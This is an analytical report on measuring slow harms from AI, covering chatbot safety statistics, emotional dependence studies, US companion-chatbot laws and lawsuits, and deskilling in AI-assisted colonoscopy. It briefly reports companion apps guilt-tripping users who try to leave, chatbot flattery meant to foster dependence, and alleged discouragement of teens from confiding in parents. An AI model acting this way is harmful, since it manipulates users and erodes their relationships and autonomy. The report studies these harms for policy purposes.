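Even a perfect count would measure bad replies, not injuries. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so a reply can be counted for faults far less serious than encouraging someone to die. Some people who received such a reply will not have been harmed, and others may have found the conversation helpful overall. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis would subtract any harm that AI prevents.

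They express their confidence as a set of probabilities. They treat each harm figure as accurate to within a factor of two and each exposure figure to within a factor of 1.5, then simulate many possible values. The results fall into four trajectories:

- escalating, if exposure and harm per unit of exposure both rise;
- mitigating, if exposure rises but harm per unit falls;
- concentrating, if exposure falls but harm per unit rises;
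- receding, if both fall.

They gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "escalating" 9.8%, and "unclassifiable" 31.6%. The "unclassifiable" weight is high because the method shifts weight to that category when a trend's direction is uncertain.

These percentages are less precise than they look. The factors of two and 1.5 are the researchers' own rough judgements. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but they are linked because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a failure rate. If their number of users were wrong by the same proportion throughout, harm and exposure would both be wrong by that proportion, and the undesired share would not change. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation depends almost entirely on OpenAI's failure rates and on how much of the year's use came after the updates.

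### Where better denominators help

The same method gives a firmer answer for driverless cars. The US vehicle regulator recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most involving property damage. A newspaper could accurately report that crashes nearly doubled, but the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Mengesha and colleagues gave this a 91% weight as "mitigating".

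Even here the denominator is an estimate, because the researchers had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's annual reports and Waymo's announced milestones. The calculation also leaves out the crashes that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

They could not classify trends in other harms because key counts were missing. Nobody counts failed AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial companies. Lawsuits and press reports had revealed about two wrongful arrests a year after mistaken facial recognition, but state and local police, who use the technology most, do not systematically publish how many searches they run. For investment scams that use deepfakes, there were complaints to the FBI but no count of how many people the scammers had approached. Even the number of victims was largely guesswork, because older surveys suggest that under 5% of consumer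 fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

Mengesha and colleagues consider "unclassifiable" a useful result because it shows what a government would need to measure. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes the result as reassurance.

### Tracking a harm through phases

Abraham and colleagues, three of whom also worked with Mengesha, borrow more directly from public health. During an epidemic, health agencies have to act on case counts that are late and incomplete. They often do so by deciding which phase an outbreak has reached, since that may be possible even when nobody knows the exact number of infections. The paper proposes six phases for a type of AI harm:

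1. No evidenced occurrence.
2. Rare occurrence.
3. Rapid expansion, with no effective controls yet.
4. Endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated, with a lower rate and less severe harm.
6. Rare and mitigated.

Different phases need different measures, from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. A harm can also return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

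Abraham and colleagues first tried to assign phases by computer. They corrected the AI Incident Database for late reporting and, where they could, adjusted for exposure and media attention. For driverless cars, they applied the same rules to the database and to California's official collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. They concluded that a statistical model can't determine the phase from press reports, and that panels of experts should decide with the model's help.

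To show that this could work, they read the database's entries on driverless cars and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, one in June 2022 that showed a second company, Cruise, had arrived, and the one that led Cruise to withdraw in October 2023. This is encouraging but a weak test, because anyone who follows the industry already knows its history. As the paper acknowledges, the turning points also reflect changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

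Deepfake risk was harder to estimate because nobody records how many people make deepfakes. The researchers instead estimated exposure from the number of "stars", a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. After this adjustment, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022 and stay high for the next 43 months, although the raw number of incidents did not surge until 2023. The result held when they varied the model's settings. But stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, and people who use simple "nudify" apps may never have heard of GitHub.

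Phases work especially poorly for slow harms. Abraham and colleagues stress that "no evidenced occurrence" means only that nobody has found evidence. A harm that rarely reaches the database could become widespread while officially remaining in the earliest phase.

### Harms that need surveys or company data

Some harms, such as conversations about suicide, are too private for incident reports to measure, and others are too common. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of sexual deepfakes made without the subject's consent, which are now common enough for a survey of the general population to detect.

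Surveys already measure exposure to chatbots fairly well. In an October 2025 survey, 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools at least weekly for mental health support. In another from earlier that year, 52% of American teenagers said they regularly used AI companions. Governments could collect such figures without any company's cooperation and use them to check companies' claims. But these figures don't show how many users are worse off as a result.

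To find that out for dependency or isolation, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who use chatbots less. They would also have to choose a cut-off, because monitoring requires a countable event and growing isolation is not one. An analyst could count the teenagers whose score on a loneliness scale rises by a certain amount in a year, but the total would depend on the amount chosen, and people could reasonably disagree about what that amount should be.

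Only the companies can see how chatbots reply across millions of private conversations. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its figures, without which Mengesha and colleagues could not have made their estimate. But it published them voluntarily, and gave some results only as graphs or relative changes. It also says that its tools will evolve and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Because comparing years requires a consistent method, a regulator checking whether these conversations were going better in 2026 than in 2025 would need OpenAI to keep running the old measurement alongside the new one, and would need Google, Character.AI and the others to start measuring too.

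## Emotional dependence on chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Jiao and colleagues coded his death as loss of life in their dataset of child-related incidents. His row also lists a wider harm (damage to public health), a main failure (overreliance or misleading human-like design), a year and a source. The dataset has no columns for how long the relationship lasted, how many hours he spent on it or what else in his life changed.

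Although no single reply may have broken a rule, the boy's case is not a pure example of slow harm. Jiao and colleagues also fault the app for lacking a way to direct him to crisis help when he showed signs of self-harm, so some of his messages should have alarmed someone. A purer example would be a teenager who used the app in the same way for as many months, never mentioned suicide, and ended up with fewer friends.

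Researchers have studied emotional dependence on chatbots more closely than most relational effects of AI, including in some randomised trials. The trials show that a chatbot's manner can make people more attached to it, but the evidence that this attachment leaves them worse off is much weaker.

### What the randomised trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial for OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, with questions about distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people and compulsive use on separate scales.

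The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, so the trial can support causal claims about voice and topic. For the same amount of daily use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. All these differences were small, with coefficients of 0.11 or less on scales of four or five points. Adjusting for daily use may have biased these comparisons, because the voices themselves increased it, from 4.35 minutes a day for text to 6.16 for the expressive voice.

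In the trial's most worrying result, participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. This is an association, because participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose marriage was breaking up that month might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier, without either causing the other. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the trial's pre-registered questions, which were about voice and topic, not heavy use.

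The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell a little over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both declines.

A second trial tested whether a chatbot's friendliness causes attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) identified a pattern in the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that goes with relationship-seeking behaviour such as joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have lived through things. By adding or subtracting set amounts of this pattern, they produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. This method is harder for a user to override than a written instruction to the model.

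They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, some about emotional and personal topics and others about government policy.

At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm version also felt about 6 points sadder on average when their conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. Most of the overall rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

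Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a distinction from addiction research. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. The researchers estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm chatbot instead of a deliberately cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations were also emotional. These are causal estimates, although the evidence for the first is modest (a one-sided p-value of 0.025). The pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and the estimates don't compare using a chatbot with not using one.

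The researchers also used a measure that did not depend on what people said about their feelings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. People in a parallel study who had talked to the chatbot only once were much less likely to do so. However, averaged over all versions, warm chatbots received no more goodbyes than cold ones.

The effect on attachment was greatest for a moderately warm version of Llama, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from unmodified Llama to the moderately warm version, and that new models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year.

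The warm and cold groups did not differ measurably in emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The confidence interval ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, which rules out all but a very small average effect over a month. People who discussed emotional subjects did slightly worse, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect this is because the political conversations had some benefit, not because the emotional ones did direct harm.

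The best causal evidence is of attachment to chatbots without a gain or loss in wellbeing. One could call this a harm because people were spending time on something they enjoyed less and that did them no good, though the same argument would apply to a good deal of television.

### Contrary evidence

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika, a companion app, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. With only about 90 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. But a follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than the chatbot, as *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes.

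Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for company were more likely to see it that way. The measure combined good and bad impacts, so this result does not show that the relationships suffered.

Several studies have found that chatbots relieve loneliness, at least briefly. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely after each daily session, and on four of the seven days they were significantly less lonely than a control group. Their loneliness also declined gradually over the week, but the control group's declined slightly faster. The experiment is good evidence of relief after a conversation, but it gives little reason to expect a lasting improvement.

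*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen, 2026) followed 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions, using diaries and interviews. Participants said the relationships improved their wellbeing, eased symptoms of mental illness and taught them social skills. The experience also raised their expectations of human partners and made them more confident about waiting for someone who would treat them well. But participants also described the relationship as a drug they could not quit, and said it had left them less interested in dating people.

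A study of 16 people cannot show how common these experiences are or what caused them, but it does show how hard they would be to classify. A count of how many people are dating would not distinguish a young woman who stopped because her standards had risen, which may be a gain, from one who stopped because a chatbot is easier, which may be a loss.

### Longer use by people who chose it

The trials lasted a month at most, and many of their participants would never have sought out a companion chatbot. In Fang and colleagues' trial, 71.5% had never used one. People who do seek out companion chatbots often say they are lonely, so a simple survey would show that users are lonelier than other people even if chatbots had no effect.

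In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Users who had kept up intensive use had lower wellbeing at the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower wellbeing.

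The paper's subtitle refers to lower wellbeing "through lower human interaction", but the study shows only an association. The researchers measured in-person contact and later chatbot use in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Someone who moved to a new city, lost touch with friends and then turned to a chatbot would fit the data equally well. The effects were also small, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations for each path. 63% of the original participants did not respond to the second survey. If those who suffered most were least likely to reply, the true association is stronger, but the opposite is also possible.

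Of the 331 people still using chatbots after a year, 217 described companionship as part of their use, up from 173 at the start. People who had used the app more intensively at first were also more likely to use it for companionship later. This descriptive evidence is directly relevant to slow harm, because the shift toward companionship took about a year and a four-week trial would have had little chance of detecting it.

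All these studies questioned users. None asked the friends and relatives who might have been seeing less of them.

### How common strong attachment is

Before their trial, Kirk and colleagues surveyed their representative sample of British adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Most of them used general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

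Strong attachment is much rarer. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI gave the same percentage for users with signs of suicidal planning, a figure Mengesha and colleagues used in their count, but the two groups only partly overlap.

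The figure is an estimate of prevalence at one time. It does not show that ChatGPT caused the attachment, or that these users would be better off without it. OpenAI also reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in such conversations by about 80%, but a user could receive good replies about the value of friendship every evening for a year without seeing any friends.

Anthropic has published more detail about its chatbot, Claude, in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. So that nobody had to read users' messages, another Claude model rated attachment and reliance on four levels. A user with moderate attachment might say "you understand me better than anyone", and one with severe reliance might say they could not get through the day without Claude. Severe attachment and severe reliance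 each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

Sharma and colleagues mainly studied what they call disempowerment, which means that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values. They treat attachment and reliance as conditions that may make disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself, and conversations with more of either did carry a higher risk. The risk was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked Claude to write their romantic messages and apparently sent them almost unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

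This study also reports prevalence and some associations. Its rates can't be compared with OpenAI's because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted users. The share of risky conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but that trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

Users approved of the risky conversations at a higher rate than average. A reporting scheme that depends on complaints could therefore miss harm, because the people most affected may be among the most satisfied. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that people liked a warm chatbot less after a month than their first impressions suggested. A company that trains a model on quick ratings could unintentionally make it more likely to foster dependence.

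For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately. If someone consulted Claude 20 times a day about every small decision, they would see 20 separate conversations, each perhaps ordinary. OpenAI's figure counts users, but only within a given week. Neither company's figure is based on tracking the same people for months.

### How the law has responded

In 2025, California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI. The table groups these responses by whether they depend on a crisis, and shows what the authorities would learn from each about a user who is dependent but never suicidal.

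| Response | What it concerns | What authorities would learn about such a user |
|---|---|---|
| California: crisis protocol and annual report | Crisis | Nothing |
| New York: crisis protocol | Crisis | Nothing |
| California: break reminders for minors | Duration | Nothing |
| New York: reminders that the chatbot is not human | Duration | Nothing |
| FTC inquiry | Design and monitoring | Possibly something, from companies' answers |
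| State lawsuits | Design and claims about safety | Possibly something, from companies' records |

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. A company may offer one only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that describes their protocols and gives the number of crisis referrals they made in the previous year.

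That number will lack a denominator, because the law does not require companies to report how many people use the chatbot. It could also rise only because a company's software gets better at detecting distress. A user who grows dependent without mentioning self-harm will not be counted.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. As enacted, the law does not require an annual report like California's.

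Lawmakers had good reasons to start with suicide. Death is irreversible, a suicidal message is fairly easy to recognise, and there is wide agreement about what a chatbot should do next. Companies have the same priority. OpenAI has worked on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. Detecting dependence would require something similar, but OpenAI has so far limited this work to self-harm and harm to others.

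### Rules on duration and design

Both states also require reminders during long sessions. In California, a company that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. New York requires companies to remind users of all ages that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues.

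Three hours is a high threshold. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, yet heavier users were already more dependent. Someone who talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes before school, at lunch and at bedtime might never see a reminder. Companies also don't have to report how often they show one, so the regulator has no record of even the most extreme use.

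The first version of SB 243 would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. It was the part of the bill closest to the European Union's rules on addictive platform design, and it would have applied whether or not a user was in crisis.

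A rule like that can be specific. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to say goodbye, for instance by making the user feel guilty. These messages significantly increased engagement. A regulator could ban them and check for them by opening the app and trying to leave, without having to prove that any particular user had become dependent. Neither state's law, as enacted, includes such a ban.

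The FTC's inquiry is broader in one respect, because it did not need a death or complaint to begin. In September 2025 the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from engagement. It used a power that lets it study an industry without alleging that anyone has broken the law. The orders gave the agency a way to obtain any data the companies had on dependence among their younger users. But the inquiry is a single study, and its focus on minors leaves out most users.

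### The state lawsuits

The lawsuits of October 2026 rely on ordinary consumer protection law. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed them separately on 14 October, but the complaints share long passages. Their main charge is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

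Florida had sued OpenAI in June. In its complaint, which focuses more on dependence, the state argues that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or even a romantic partner to increase engagement and revenue, Shanley reported in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. Florida asks the court to find ChatGPT a public nuisance, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

To prove deception, the state has to show that what the company told consumers was misleading. It can do so with evidence about a product's general effects, without pointing to an incident, so a court could in principle hold OpenAI responsible for dependence that never ended in a crisis. But most of the examples in the eight complaints are of physical harm or things that can lead to it, such as encouraging suicide, violence or delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. This is probably sensible advocacy, since a judge or jury will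 find a death more persuasive than an average change of 0.1 on a questionnaire.

Arizona alleges something more like a relational effect. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), the state says that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. OpenAI replied that it has built safeguards for teenagers, that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. The average is relevant to how common heavy use is, but the court would need the whole distribution to rule out a small group of very heavy users.

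In June 2026, a coalition of 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged, Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The subpoena may give the states evidence of how individuals' use changes over months, which neither California's nor New York's companion law asks for.

But litigation is slow. The states are modeling their approach on their case against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media. By then Instagram, one of the platforms involved, had been running for almost 16 years. The settlement bound only Meta, although the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

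California could get some of the same information sooner by expanding the annual report that SB 243 already requires. Companies could report how many users they have, what share show signs of heightened attachment, and how many of those users showed the same signs a year earlier. OpenAI already estimates the share who show these signs. To report the year-earlier figure, a company would have to track individual users' emotional attachment for a year, and many users might reasonably object to that.

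Sue Anne Teo, who studies human rights and AI at the Harvard Kennedy School, warns against regulating on the basis of extreme cases and moral panic, since most people describe their experiences with chatbots as quite positive. But she thinks the law deals poorly with vulnerability that emerges during a relationship with a chatbot, because it usually protects groups identified in advance, such as children. She is following ten people for a year to see what such vulnerability looks like. She thinks finding meaning through a chatbot may be fine for an individual, but that a society would become lonelier if many people gave up on human relationships because they were too difficult.

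## Doctors' skills after AI assistance in colonoscopy

Professionals can come to depend on AI too, which may harm other people. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, researchers in Poland reported that after experienced doctors began using AI on some days, they found fewer adenomas when they worked without it, although the software had not malfunctioned. Later studies have not confirmed this decline, but if it is real, the rules for reporting problems with medical devices would be very unlikely to reveal it.

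The usual measure of a doctor's performance in colonoscopy is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Missed adenomas can become cancers years later. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch analysis of 188,730 people, with a median follow-up of seven years. Patients whose doctors had lower detection rates were 2.5 to 3.3 times as likely to develop bowel cancer more than four years after the examination as patients of the doctors with the highest rates. The finding is an association, and such cancers were rare (138 in all), but it gives hospitals a good reason to care about the detection rate.

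### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software at the end of 2021. The software analyses the camera's video as the doctor works and marks suspected growths on the screen. It turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

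The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, while doctors were getting used to it. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

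On days with the software on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, no better than before the clinics had it. Across all days after the software arrived, with it on or off, the rate was 24.0%. If AI caused the whole change, introducing it made the clinics worse at finding adenomas. Most trials suggest that such software improves detection, so something else may well have lowered the rate both on days with the software and on days without it.

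A heavier workload is one possible explanation for the drop in detection. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have found fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase in colonoscopies mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different patients without being busier overall.

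Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups probably still differed in other ways. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out, which can affect how much they find.

A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five women's combined rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

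The number of advanced adenomas found, the more dangerous kind, did not fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across both periods, too few to reveal a moderate decline. The average number of adenomas of all kinds found per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop was similar to the drop in the detection rate, but it was not statistically significant.

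Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Osmani suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In an earlier experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when detection software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to mark the screen might search less thoroughly without it. For a patient examined without AI, a bad habit is as harmful as a lost skill, but the doctor could probably correct the habit faster.

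### Follow-up studies

The closest follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

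| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group measurably lost skill. The inexperienced doctors appeared to keep some of their improvement, but mostly because those with higher detection rates carried out more of the final examinations. The improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end than at the start, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. That range excludes a fall in odds as large as the Polish estimate of 31%, but not a fall of up to 24%.

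Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they were paying it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

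A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a hospital that had put the software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without it did not fall, and the doctors who had been best at the start improved. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but cautioned that it came from one centre and that the team included developers of the software.

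*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the rooms without AI, doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often, and also found more of the larger adenomas. The letter's explanation is one reading of secondary results from a study that did not randomise patients, and in pooled randomised trials, doctors using AI found advanced growths slightly more often. The letter also argues that the detection rate predicts cancer probably because it reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel. If software raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas, a high rate may no longer be evidence of a careful doctor.

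For now, a lasting loss of skill is a reasonable hypothesis supported by one contested study. Budzyń and colleagues described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to critics.

### Whether patients gain overall

Even a real loss of skill might be worth accepting if the software helps enough when doctors use it. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this gap overstates the benefit, because doctors who use AI on some patients in a trial may become worse at examining the others without it.

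One study largely avoids this problem because it compared whole facilities that received the software with whole facilities that did not. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the health system for US military veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without it, a net gain of about 4.9 percentage points.

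As a rough illustration, suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate by 4.9 points when it is on and, as the Polish result suggests, lowers it by 6 points when it is off. A clinic would then find adenomas in more patients overall if it used AI in more than about 55% of examinations. The Polish centres used it in 53%. The 4.9-point and 6-point figures come from very different patients, so the exact threshold means little, but using AI on alternate days could be the worst arrangement for a clinic whose doctors become dependent on it.

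Always leaving the software on would not remove the risk entirely, because the software can fail or become unavailable, for example during a cyberattack, and doctors move to hospitals that lack it. The software also does not help equally with every kind of growth. In the veterans' study, it did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can also lead to cancer. A doctor who searched less carefully because the software was on might miss more of these.

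It is also uncertain whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents more cancer. Many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. The veterans' health system still judged the evidence good enough to buy the software for all its facilities. Jason Dominitz, who led the study, still considers the effect on doctors' own skills an open question.

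### Why no device report would arise

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, according to eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* Hospitals must report suspected device-related deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. They do not have to report malfunctions.

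The European Union's AI Act leaves injuries from medical devices to device law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), manufacturers must report serious incidents involving their devices.

A loss of skill like the one in Poland would meet almost none of the five conditions that incident rules assume. It has no date, because it is a difference between two averages. The software worked as its maker designed it to, and it was switched off during the examinations in question. The American rule does not strictly require a malfunction when someone has been seriously injured, but to report such an injury, a doctor would have to suspect a device that was not used in that day's examination.

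No victim can be identified either. At the earlier detection rate, the Polish doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, 39 more than they did. If they missed adenomas in 39 people, those people are among the 503 in whom they found none, and nobody can tell which they are. If one of them develops cancer six years later, doctors may not suspect a missed adenoma. Nanette van Roermund, who presented the Dutch analysis, said specialists have often assumed that cancers found more than four years after a colonoscopy grew from new polyps.

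The cause would be just as hard to trace. Researchers with data on 1,443 examinations still disagree about whether AI was responsible, so a hospital investigating a single cancer could not determine this. The manufacturer has the main duty to report but may have no information about examinations done with its product switched off. The clinic has that information but no duty to look for a trend in it.

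Article 88 of the European Union regulation comes closer to a rule for slow harm. It requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. One could argue that doctors' declining skill is a side-effect of detection software, but the manufacturer would have to expect it and find a way to measure it.

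Regulators have learned little about such risks from existing reports. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of reports on AI devices and finds that the database omits the most significant risks, such as those from unrepresentative training data. The paper recommends monitoring these devices in ways that do not depend on reports of individual events.

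### How clinics could detect a loss of skill

The most direct method is to test doctors without the software. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, propose that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators. They also want doctors to practise regularly with the software off, in routine work or in simulations. They don't regard every loss of skill as harmful, since a doctor who spends less effort spotting polyps may spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider such a loss unsafe when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities doctors need if the AI is missing or wrong.

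By a standard calculation, a clinic's audit would need about 820 examinations done without AI before the software arrived, and another 820 done without AI afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. A group of clinics could do that many in a few months, but an individual doctor could not, so one doctor's results would mostly be noise.

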